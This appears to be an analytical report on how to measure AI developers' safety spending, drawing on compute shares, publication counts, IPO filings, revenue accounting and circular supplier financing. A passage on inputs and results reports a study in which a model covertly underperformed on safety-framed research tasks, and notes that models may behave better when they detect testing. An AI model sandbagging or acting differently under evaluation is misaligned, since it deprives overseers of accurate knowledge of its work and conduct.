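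Daniel Kokotajlo's count of the people working on AGI safety at OpenAI has the advantage of coming from an insider, since insiders know who does the work regardless of job title. However, it compares the number of safety staff only with earlier numbers, so it shows a decline but not what share of the company works on safety.

Headcount is an unreliable guide to how much compute goes to safety. If safety researchers are 10% of a company's researchers and use 6% of its research compute, each uses a little over half as much as the average researcher in other areas. Managers might be giving them too little compute, or their work might need less, as when they read through a model's answers for signs of deception. In either case, an outsider who assumed equal compute per person would overestimate safety's share by two-thirds.

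Bengio, Hinton and their coauthors cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. The estimate covers the whole field, including universities, and counts papers instead of compute, so it is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, even though the figures look close.

Counts of safety papers usually depend on sorting a large database by topic, with keywords or a program trained to recognize such papers. Because safety is such a small category, minor sorting errors can greatly distort the count. If 2,000 of the 100,000 papers in a database are about safety, a program that finds 90% of them (1,800) and wrongly labels 1% of the other 98,000 as safety papers (980) will report a total of 2,780. That is 2.8% of the database instead of 2%, and more than a third of the papers reported aren't about safety. The result also depends on whether researchers include subjects such as fairness,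 privacy and resistance to hacking.

A bigger problem with using papers to estimate a single developer's safety work is that companies choose what to publish. They have good reasons to share safety research, which can help everyone and improves their reputation, and to keep their best training methods secret. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 projects, 50 of them on safety. If it publishes 40 of the safety projects and 60 of the others, safety accounts for 40% of its papers but 5% of its projects. Papers can also understate work on misuse, since publishing the details of a filter may help people get around it.

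Both kinds of count show change better than they measure a budget. If the counting method stays the same every year, many of the errors stay roughly constant, so a sharp fall probably reflects a real change. Even then, a drop in safety papers could mean that the company had become more secretive.

### Work that makes models both safer and easier to sell

Anthropic chose to leave out research that improves both safety and capability. This choice matters a lot because much of the work that makes models safer also makes them better products.

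Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest case of safety spending that is hard to separate from other spending. Much of this training happens during reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. When one training run serves all of those goals, no one can tell from the logs which chip-hours went to honesty.

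Misuse filters raise a different problem. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a biological weapon clearly serves public safety, but it also lets the developer sell a model that it might otherwise have to hold back, as when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. An accountant could reasonably treat the filter as a cost of doing business, like the locks on a pharmacy's medicine cabinet. Running the filter isn't research, though designing it may be.

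Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers hope to use it to catch a model that is hiding its aims. The same tools can help engineers find out why a model keeps making mistakes in arithmetic, and fixing those mistakes makes the model more capable. The two uses may be years apart, so even the researchers may not know at the start whether to label their project as safety or capabilities work.

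A developer could count mixed work in full, in part, or not at all. Any partial share would be arbitrary, and the people choosing it would usually work for the company whose record depended on it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss how to define capabilities work rather than safety work. They need a definition because they want to slow AI progress by restricting how much compute companies use to make models more capable, through law or voluntary commitments. Restricting the work it covers has to slow progress substantially, even if companies relabel or adjust their projects to escape it. The definition also has to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

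Westover and Sheffield propose a definition of "capabilities activities" that covers only some of what an AI company does, although one that covered everything would pass all of these tests. They prefer the narrower definition partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep getting access to models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. But they would rather label harmless work as capabilities work than fail to label work that speeds up AI. If their rules prove too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both.

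Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety. Under that rule, most instruction training would count as capabilities work, and so would an interpretability project that helped engineers train better models.

This caution makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, because a company under pressure would look for loopholes, but it makes an estimate of safety spending closer to a minimum. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable when the aim is to slow training, but it would leave out safety work whose main cost is salaries.

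A strict definition could also distort research if outsiders used it to grade companies. A developer that got credit only for work with no commercial use might drop a promising project on making models more honest, because honesty also helps sell models. For checking a spending pledge, a loose definition is probably still riskier. Developers would avoid much of the problem by reporting spending on pure safety work separately from spending on safety work that also has commercial uses.

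### How the answer moves from 1.8% to 7.6%

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for serving customers. Safety gets 6% of the research compute, or 3.6 units. The developer also uses 4 of the 40 units serving customers to run misuse filters.

| What counts as safety | Units | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| Safety research plus misuse filters | 7.6 | 7.6% |
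| Safety research, with half of it reclassified as capabilities work | 1.8 | 1.8% |

The largest share is more than four times the smallest, even though the developer's allocation of chips is the same in both cases. If the developer also counted 6 units of instruction training as safety work, it could report 13.6%. It could use that figure in a press release while a critic cited 1.8%, and both figures would be accurate.

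Dean and Larsen use made-up but plausible numbers to illustrate what a developer might disclose. Capabilities research gets 64% of compute, other research 4%, and safeguard classifiers 4%. Most of the remainder serves customers or sits idle. Other research is then just under 6% of research compute, similar to Anthropic's figure for safety, but only 4% of all compute, or 8% with the classifiers added. Excluding idle chips from the total raises the 4% slightly, to 4.3%.

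The choice of measure also affects the trend. If sales double at the developer with 100 units in the earlier example, serving customers takes 80 units, including 8 for misuse filters. Research stays at 60, so total compute rises to 140. Safety research falls from 3.6% of the total to 2.6%, while safety research and filters together rise from 7.6% to 8.3%. Sales growth caused both changes, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would conclude that safety was losing or gaining ground.

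### Do inputs say anything about results?

Some people would object that all of this measures compute and money, which are only inputs, when what the public needs is safer AI. A team could learn nothing from an experiment that uses a million chip-hours, while two researchers with a good idea and a few chips make real progress. A target can make this worse, because a team that has to use 10% of the company's compute by the end of the quarter and has used only 7% may run its experiments at a larger scale than necessary.

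The objection is stronger now that AI agents do much of the research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. A company could record the compute used for such work as safety spending in good faith and get less safety research from it than it thought.

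A high safety share is weak evidence that a developer's models are safe, but a very low share is more informative to an outsider because some safety research requires a lot of compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team, however talented, could not have run experiments on large models without the chips to run them on.

Results are also hard to measure. A disaster that safety research prevented leaves no record, and a year without a disaster may only mean that models weren't yet capable of causing one. Developers can report test scores, but they often choose the tests, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Counting papers rewards short, easy projects. These problems don't make inputs a good substitute for results, but an outsider who relied on results alone would often have very little evidence.

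Inputs show what a company gives up for safety. Every chip that runs a safety experiment could have trained a better product, so the split of compute between the two reflects what managers chose when they competed. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar argument for tracking compute, saying that the split shows where developers are focusing and how that changes over time. The company added that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips are physical and leave records of their use, so compute is much easier to audit than a researcher's attention.

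Detecting cuts to safety research requires knowing both its amount and its share of all research. Suppose a developer's research compute doubles from 60 units to 120 while the part used for safety grows from 3.6 to 5.4. Safety researchers can run 50% more experiments, but their share has fallen from 6% to 4.5%. The smaller share is worrying if the need for safety research grows with the models' capabilities, for example because new dangers appear faster than researchers can study them.

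The definition of safety spending must also stay the same, or a company could hide a cut by relabeling other work. A developer that cut safety research from 3.6 units to 2.4 could count 1.2 units of instruction training as safety spending and report 6% again.

Data from a single week can't show a cut. Anthropic has said it hopes to keep publishing these measurements. A second figure, counted the same way, would reveal more about its priorities than a more precise version of the first.

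## What do the developers' accounts show, and what do they leave out?

Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute covered a single week, and the company decided what to count. Financial accounts cover quarters and years and follow rules that the company didn't write, so they should be a better source. In 2026, two of the leading American developers published their accounts to sell shares.

### Who publishes accounts

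| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on November 19 | Its own accounts |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June | SpaceX's accounts, with an AI segment |
| OpenAI | Confidential draft filing, no listing date | Leaks and press reports |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's accounts |
| Meta | Listed | Accounts that also cover its social networks |
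| Zhipu and MiniMax (China) | Listed in Hong Kong since January | Their own accounts |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private | No accounts |

A company that does little besides AI reveals more in its accounts than an AI division of a much larger company does, because even very large sums can be hidden in the larger company's totals. Google's cloud deal with Anthropic is one of Anthropic's two largest compute deals, but according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it appears in Google's filings only as part of a cloud backlog worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A safety team's budget is far smaller, so it would be even harder to identify.

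OpenAI submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June. According to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026), at the end of September it still had no date for a listing that would force it to publish audited figures. A month later, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* that the listing was expected the following year. The public may not have much time to study Anthropic's accounts before the company starts pitching its shares to investors. It could do so 15 days after publishing its filing, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

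### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic's revenue from January to June 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, but the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses on record. The table shows the steps from revenue to net loss, using figures EconoTimes and Parekh took from the filing. The two "remainder" rows show what is left after subtracting the reported items, and small gaps are due to rounding.

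| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.9 |
| Other operating costs (remainder) | −8.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar contracts | −72.4 |
| Fair-value losses on note purchase agreements | −8.8 |
| Other items (remainder) | +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

Excluding non-cash revaluations, the business nearly broke even. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash, whereas they had used $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

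Anthropic also published a more flattering number, an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. To get from a $693 million loss to that profit, the company left out about $2.3 billion of costs. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, these included share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Technology companies commonly leave out share-based pay, and doing so helps investors see how much cash the business needs. But paying staff in shares is still a cost to existing owners, because it shrinks their stakes.

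The adjusted number is the wrong starting point for estimating safety spending because it excludes shares given as pay. If a safety researcher earns $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares, the adjusted costs include only the $400,000. They would also exclude shares donated to a public-benefit cause.

Anthropic's audited accounts stop at the end of 2025, so all of these half-year figures are unaudited. Anthropic also chose what to leave out of "adjusted operating income", because accounting standards don't define the term. The lack of an audit matters more than usual because the company has grown so fast. According to Parekh, revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. More than three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026 came after the last audited year, so the audit opinion covers a much smaller company than the one investors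 bought into. That is no reason to think the interim numbers are wrong, since executives and banks can face lawsuits over false figures in a filing.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and in such cases accountants restate earlier years as if the companies had always been one. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does this for xAI and for X Holdings, the parent of the social network X, which xAI had bought in 2025. The restated accounts, which include audited annual statements, gave outsiders several years of xAI's results, but only combined with those of X and of SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses.

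The combined company had a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, and lost another $4.3 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a breakdown on Dave Manuel's website, attributes the losses to the AI segment.

By October, SpaceX had reported its first profit as a public company, and its AI business was responsible, according to *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026). SpaceX also rents data centers to Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors gives the price in its prospectus as $1.25 billion a month. Rent on that scale could make a losing segment profitable even if xAI's models still lost money, and without any change in how xAI builds or tests them. The profit might mean that xAI could afford more safety research, but it doesn't show whether xAI was spending the money that way.

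SpaceX disclosed that it spent roughly $3 billion in 2025 on research and development for Starship, its reusable rocket, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. Investors presumably want this number because the company's future depends heavily on the rocket. But the disclosure also shows that a company can calculate and publish the cost of a single research program. An AI developer could do the same for safety research, although it would be harder to decide which costs to include.

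### Where the safety money goes in the accounts

US accounting standards require a company to disclose its total spending on research and development. The total includes researchers' pay, materials, equipment, work by contractors and a share of overheads. A cost counts if the work seeks new knowledge or a new or better product. The standards don't separate work that makes a product safer from work that makes it more powerful, so the costs of an experiment on deceptive models and an experiment on faster training go into the same total.

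Some safety work doesn't count as research. Testing a new model before release usually does, because the model is still in development. Routine checks on a product already on sale, such as running misuse filters, are usually a cost of serving customers. The salaries of staff who write safety policies or deal with regulators may count as administration. A developer's safety spending is therefore likely to be spread over at least three lines, none of which is labeled "safety".

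The main figures in Anthropic's filing, as listed by EconoTimes, include exact amounts for revenue, compute, the note revaluation and the operating loss, but none for safety. The filing is about 240,000 words long, so it could include an amount for a particular piece of safety work, but Anthropic would have had to disclose it voluntarily. Similarly, SpaceX gives a cost for Starship, but there is no well-known figure for the cost of making xAI's models safe.

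Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Applied to the first half of the year, that share would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, which is roughly what Anthropic would have lost in sales if it had caught all of these customers immediately and turned them away. The estimate covers every kind of violation, and many may have had nothing to do with catastrophic harm. It also measures lost sales, whereas a spending pledge concerns expenses. Investors can still use it to gauge how much strict enforcement might cost them, and they can watch whether it changes.

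### What the filings tell investors about safety and profit

Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that it has a duty to balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against its public benefit purpose. A careful investor would conclude that the company might sometimes accept a lower profit, but could not tell how much lower.

The section on risk factors is far longer, at about 94 pages. Companies write these sections largely to protect themselves, because an investor who read a warning has a weaker case in court later. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which appears alongside the usual warnings about competition. Anthropic also says that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and warns that some might leave if they felt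 the company wasn't living up to it, so neglecting safety could hurt shareholders too.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, accuses Anthropic of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the filing could lead investors to underestimate what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. But Anthropic may really have become less willing to make sacrifices, since it will soon answer to public shareholders. The filing alone can't show which is true, though a record of safety spending before and after the listing would help.

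MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX named the European Union's AI Act and new AI safety laws in California and New York as particular risks for xAI. Investors can learn from this that safety rules could be expensive, but they learn little about what xAI would do for safety if no law required it.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, argues that a prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders and ignores how it could harm everyone else. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti has a stake in the idea because he runs a register of AI harms that such a statement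 might draw on, but his description of a prospectus is accurate. Its intended readers are deciding whether to buy shares, and they care about a safety budget mainly as a cost or as protection against lawsuits.

### Was OpenAI's revenue $50 billion or $70 billion?

In autumn 2026, outsiders could not establish OpenAI's revenue to within $20 billion. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put the figure at about $50 billion.

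Both numbers are annualized, meaning that sales over a recent period are projected over a full year. A company that sold $4.2 billion in its latest month has annualized revenue of about $50 billion, regardless of what it sold in the previous eleven months. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the whole third quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That revenue equals $40 billion a year, which is less than the annualized figure for the end of September because sales had grown during the quarter.

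The remaining gap arose partly because the companies count sales through partners differently. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that Anthropic reports gross revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI reports certain partner sales net. The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Both methods follow accounting rules and lead to the same profit.

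Sources told Axios that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, so that investors could compare the two companies. Even if OpenAI sold everything through partners that kept 20% of each sale, $50 billion of net revenue would be only $62.5 billion gross. Reaching $70 billion would require a larger partner share or some other addition, such as Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models.

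Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects several other, conflicting accounts of the figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated $70 billion to investors at an event. A source told CNN that the number didn't come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that annualized revenue had grown 70% since the end of June. That investor may have mistakenly applied the 70% to annualized revenue in mid-August, which an earlier report had put above $40 billion. Growth of 70% from $40 billion gives $68 billion. But if annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June.

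Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, so the same number had appeared both as a disputed fact and as a forecast. The Wall Street Journal reported that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

Confusion over revenue carries over to any safety pledge stated as a share of it. Take a developer whose customers pay $100, of which a partner keeps $20, and which spends $4 on safety:

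| Method | Revenue | Safety spending | Safety as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | $100 | $4 | 4% |
| Net | $80 | $4 | 5% |

If this developer had promised 5%, it would be keeping its promise under only one of the two methods. It could also raise its reported share from 4% to 5% by changing its contracts with partners, without hiring any more researchers. The effect is smaller for a company that sells only part of its output through partners. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those partners handled half of its sales and kept 20% of that revenue, a 4% share of gross revenue would be 4.4% of net.

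### The case for keeping accounts private

A private developer can reasonably ask why it should publish accounts at all. Listed companies publish theirs because they raise money from the public, and members of the public can't each negotiate for information. Investors in a private company can demand audited accounts before they invest, and OpenAI's investors evidently receive figures that the public doesn't. On this view, a voter who hasn't invested in OpenAI has no more claim to see its accounts than those of any other private company.

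Publishing detailed costs also helps competitors. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Parekh predicts that OpenAI "will price against them" now that these numbers are public. A rival that knows Anthropic's costs can work out how far Anthropic could cut its prices. Anthropic accepted this disadvantage in exchange for access to public investors. OpenAI can still read Anthropic's accounts without publishing its own.

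These are good arguments against forcing every developer to publish full accounts, but they are weaker as a defense of secrecy about a safety pledge. The bakery has made no such pledge. A developer that publicly promises to spend money on safety, and gains goodwill from the promise, has given the public a reason to ask whether the money was spent. People outside the company also bear some of the risk the promise was supposed to reduce, as Chakravorti stresses, and they can't protect themselves by selling shares.

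Rivals are also less of a concern when a developer publishes only the percentage of its research chips used for safety. If it also disclosed that a 6% share came to 6,000 chips, anyone could calculate that research used 100,000 in total. The developer could avoid this by showing the chip counts only to an auditor.

### What a listing changes

The argument over OpenAI's revenue would probably have been short if OpenAI had been a listed company. A listed company explains in the notes to its accounts how it counts partner sales, and it either uses the same method from quarter to quarter or explains the change. Investors can then convert the figures themselves.

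Going public can quickly fill gaps in a company's accounts, as it did with Anthropic's third-quarter results. The company's October 26 filing left those results blank. Because growth had slowed, some people suspected Anthropic of hiding bad news. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely. The quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and the company had already shown investors its revenue for the quarter, $16.8 billion. Anthropic published results through September before its shares began trading.

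Regular accounts also give outsiders a total to compare a safety pledge with. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A pledge to spend $400 million a year on safety compute would have equaled almost all of that spending in 2023, but only about 1% of it at the latest rate. Before the filing, outsiders had only estimates and leaks for this comparison.

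A listing reveals much less about safety spending, partly because the amount is small. The rough estimate for Anthropic's safety research compute in the first half of 2026, $215 million to $430 million, is only about 1% to 3% of the company's operating costs. Companies publish accounts to inform investors about things that could change the value of their shares, and an expense of that size seldom gets its own line. Safety spending might grow enough to get one, or shareholders might ask for the figure, but a listing doesn't guarantee either.

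Shareholders of a listed developer would see a cut to its whole research budget in the next quarterly report, but not a shift within that budget. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a quarter on research, including $600 million on safety, and then moves half of the safety money into training its next model. The quarterly report would look the same as before, because research spending would still be $10 billion and profit would be unchanged.

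## How do circular investments work, and do they make safety promises harder to trust?

In a circular investment, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. AI developers often raise money from the same firms they buy from, which makes their accounts harder to interpret. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, as do some of the cloud companies that rent computing power to them.

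### How the money moves

In the simplest version, a chip maker buys new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the cash on the chip maker's chips. It may buy them directly or rent them from a cloud company that buys them. The chip maker makes a sale and keeps the shares.

A cloud company can make part of its investment in cloud credit instead of cash. Suppose it invests $4 billion in cash and $6 billion in credit that the developer can spend only in the investor's own data centers. The developer can't use the credit to hire researchers or rent cheaper chips elsewhere. Some of Microsoft's early funding for OpenAI came as cloud credit.

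A supplier can also reward a customer with warrants, which are rights to buy the supplier's shares at a fixed price. If that price is one cent, the shares are nearly free. The warrants vest, or become usable, as the customer buys more chips, so they work like a rebate that grows with the supplier's share price.

Finally, a supplier can guarantee a developer's rent or debts. No money moves at first, but lenders will fund a data center more cheaply if a rich chip maker has promised to pay when the developer can't.

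### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chip maker called Alder pays $10 billion for a tenth of Larch, the imaginary developer, which values Larch at $100 billion. Larch spends all the money on Alder's chips, which cost Alder $3 billion to make. The table compares this with what would happen if other investors put in the $10 billion, or if nobody did.

| $ billion | Alder invests | Other investors do | Nobody does |
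|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's revenue | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Alder's profit before tax | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change in Alder's cash | −3 | +7 | 0 |
| Alder's shares in Larch | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in Larch's cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larch's new chips | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Larch's valuation | 100 | 100 | No new price |

In every case, Larch has no revenue until it sells something made with the chips. Alder reports the same revenue and profit no matter who supplies the money, but when Alder supplies it, Alder ends up with shares instead of cash. In effect, Alder has traded chips that cost $3 billion for a tenth of Larch.

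That is a good trade if Larch prospers. If Larch's value falls by 80%, Alder's shares in Larch are worth $2 billion, less than the chips cost to make, but the $10 billion sale stays in Alder's past results. If a later investor values Larch at $200 billion, Alder can record a $10 billion gain even if Larch has no new customers.

Outsiders can see what Alder invested and sold, but not whether Larch would have found the money elsewhere. If it would have, the investment added nothing to Alder's sales; otherwise, the whole sale depended on the investment.

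### What suppliers have actually paid

Headlines about these deals often give the most a supplier might invest. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, was calling that figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). BlockEden.xyz's *The Great AI Circular Financing Loop* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion instead, and that Huang said this might be its last investment in OpenAI.

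Nvidia was reported in July to be in talks to guarantee about $250 billion for an OpenAI data center. Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, a website that maps these deals, puts all the Nvidia financing for OpenAI reported that month at $600 billion. In August, Nvidia signed a $105 billion guarantee.

| Arrangement | Paid or signed | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion investment; $105 billion guarantee | Nvidia chips, mostly through data center companies |
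| AMD and OpenAI | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | Up to six gigawatts of AMD chips |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.6 billion paid by September 2025, of $13 billion promised | Cloud services; $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft in 2025 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia with Anthropic | Both have invested; they announced limits of $5 billion and $10 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud services, running on Nvidia chips |
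| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion paid by June 2026; $15 billion more available | At least $110 billion of Amazon cloud services by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | About $10 billion in 2026, plus earlier investments | Google cloud services and chips |

The Amazon figures are easiest to check because Amazon and Anthropic both file accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) divides Amazon's $18 billion into $8 billion of convertible notes, bought from 2023 to 2025, and two $5 billion share purchases in the second quarter of 2026. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. The figure for Google's 2026 investment comes from economist Dean Baker's *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), which lists only one of Amazon's two purchases that year, so its Google total may be incomplete too.

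The AMD deal involves no cash investment. According to *The NVIDIA &lt;-&gt; OpenAI Circular-Funding Web*, an anonymous web page published under the name pq-cybarg, OpenAI received warrants to buy about 10% of AMD at one cent per share. The first warrants vest when OpenAI has taken enough chips to draw one gigawatt of power, and the last vest at six gigawatts. At a share price of $200, the full set would be worth $32 billion. The same page lists Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring.

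Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, up from $4.95 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That is small compared with Nvidia's sales, which were $212 billion in the last six of those nine months. Even if all the invested money had come back as chip orders, it would have paid for only about a quarter of those sales. But this comparison leaves out guarantees, which had reached $118 billion and can support sales without Nvidia spending anything.

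### How accountants treat these deals

US accounting rules address the most obvious abuse, in which a supplier gives a customer money and counts all of it as sales when the customer spends it on the supplier's products. A supplier that pays a customer must subtract the payment from its revenue unless it gets something distinct in return, such as shares, at a fair price. If Alder pays $10 billion for Larch shares worth only $8 billion, the extra $2 billion is a discount on the chips, and Alder should report $8 billion of revenue.

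The rule is harder to apply when the customer is private, because nobody can look up what its shares are worth. The best evidence is usually the price that investors paid in the latest funding round. If Alder was the main investor, that evidence comes partly from Alder itself.

Warrants reduce revenue too. If a chip maker sells $10 billion of chips and grants the buyer warrants worth $1 billion, it reports $9 billion in revenue. Accountants generally fix the value of the warrants when the chip maker grants them. If the chip maker's share price then triples, the buyer's rebate grows, but the chip maker's revenue doesn't fall any further.

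Developers' own sales can raise the same problem. Mind Matters' *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways* describes a Wall Street Journal article about joint ventures with investment firms, in which developers might in effect be paying partners to use their software. The title's claim of likely fraud goes further than the evidence, because paying a distributor is lawful, and whether the revenue is overstated depends on how the developer accounts for the payments.

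Separate rules cover related parties, meaning companies or people close enough to influence each other's decisions. A company must disclose material transactions with related parties, including the nature of the relationship and the amounts. It can't describe the terms as those of an ordinary market deal unless it can support that claim, but it doesn't have to show what an unrelated customer would have paid.

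A shareholder with more than 10% of a company's votes automatically counts as a related party. Amazon and Google will own about 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after its listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, but the two companies could still qualify if they have significant influence over Anthropic, which takes judgment to establish.

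### What happened in telecoms around 2000

During the internet boom, makers of telephone equipment lent young network companies the money to buy it. Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by 2000. The practice was lawful, and Lucent could record a sale if it reasonably expected the customer to pay. But many customers had too little revenue to repay their loans. One, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

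In 2004 the SEC charged Lucent with fraud over other conduct, alleging that the company had improperly recorded more than $1.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000. Staff had made side deals with customers, such as promising credits or a right to return goods, so some sales weren't final. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the charges.

Network companies also swapped capacity with one another. Suppose two companies each sell the other 20 years of fiber-optic capacity for $100 million. If each records its sale immediately but spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, both report $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of cost in the first year, though neither is any richer. A swap could be legitimate if both companies needed the routes. The SEC charged the phone company Qwest with fraudulently recording $3.8 billion of revenue, partly from sales of this kind. It also settled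 with executives of Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002, over poor disclosure of swaps, without alleging fraud.

Nvidia rejects the comparison with telecoms. TechSpot's *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers* quotes a leaked memo in which the company denied relying on vendor financing to increase its revenue. Buying shares differs from lending because shares don't have to be repaid, so a developer that misses its targets can't default on them. Larch would also get chips it could use, whereas some of the swapped fiber had no traffic to carry. Nvidia's guarantee is closer to what Lucent did, because Nvidia would have to pay in cash if the tenant couldn't.

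The main lesson from telecoms is that supplier finance can fail without fraud. Lucent lent to Winstar honestly, but the loans were still worthless after Winstar went bankrupt.

### The case for supplier finance

Suppliers finance customers in many industries, as Fortune (2025) pointed out when Nvidia announced its $100 billion plan. A chip maker may judge an AI developer better than a bank would, because it knows how well the chips work and how many the developer uses. It can also resell repossessed chips more easily than a bank can. If it takes shares in the developer, it accepts some of the risk that the developer will fail in return for part of the profit if the developer succeeds. Baker criticizes the AI deals but sees nothing wrong with a big company investing in a promising startup that is also a customer.

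The supplier also usually pays only part of the bill. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* estimates that one gigawatt of data center capacity costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia would receive about $35 billion. Under the original plan, Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion per gigawatt. Investors and lenders with no chips to sell would have had to provide most of the money, and they had good reason to ask whether the project made sense. Huang defended the investments on similar grounds, saying that Nvidia puts in a little money and gets a lot back.

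That defense is weaker when outside lenders rely on the supplier's guarantee, because they then have less reason to assess the developer themselves.

Central banks have been more concerned about how hard the deals are to understand than about any single deal. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is for AI. It also called AI financing opaque because so many of the companies own shares in one another and have promised to buy from and fund one another.

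That month, the US Federal Reserve reported that seven large companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, had over $3 trillion of obligations that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). More than $1 trillion was in leases that hadn't started, and the rest was in guarantees and non-cancellable contracts. These are maximum amounts over many years, and the Fed cautions against comparing them directly with debt. The chip makers' guarantees include promises about what used chips will be worth (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese news summary of the report). The Fed found that chip makers and cloud companies often also buy shares in the customers they support this way.

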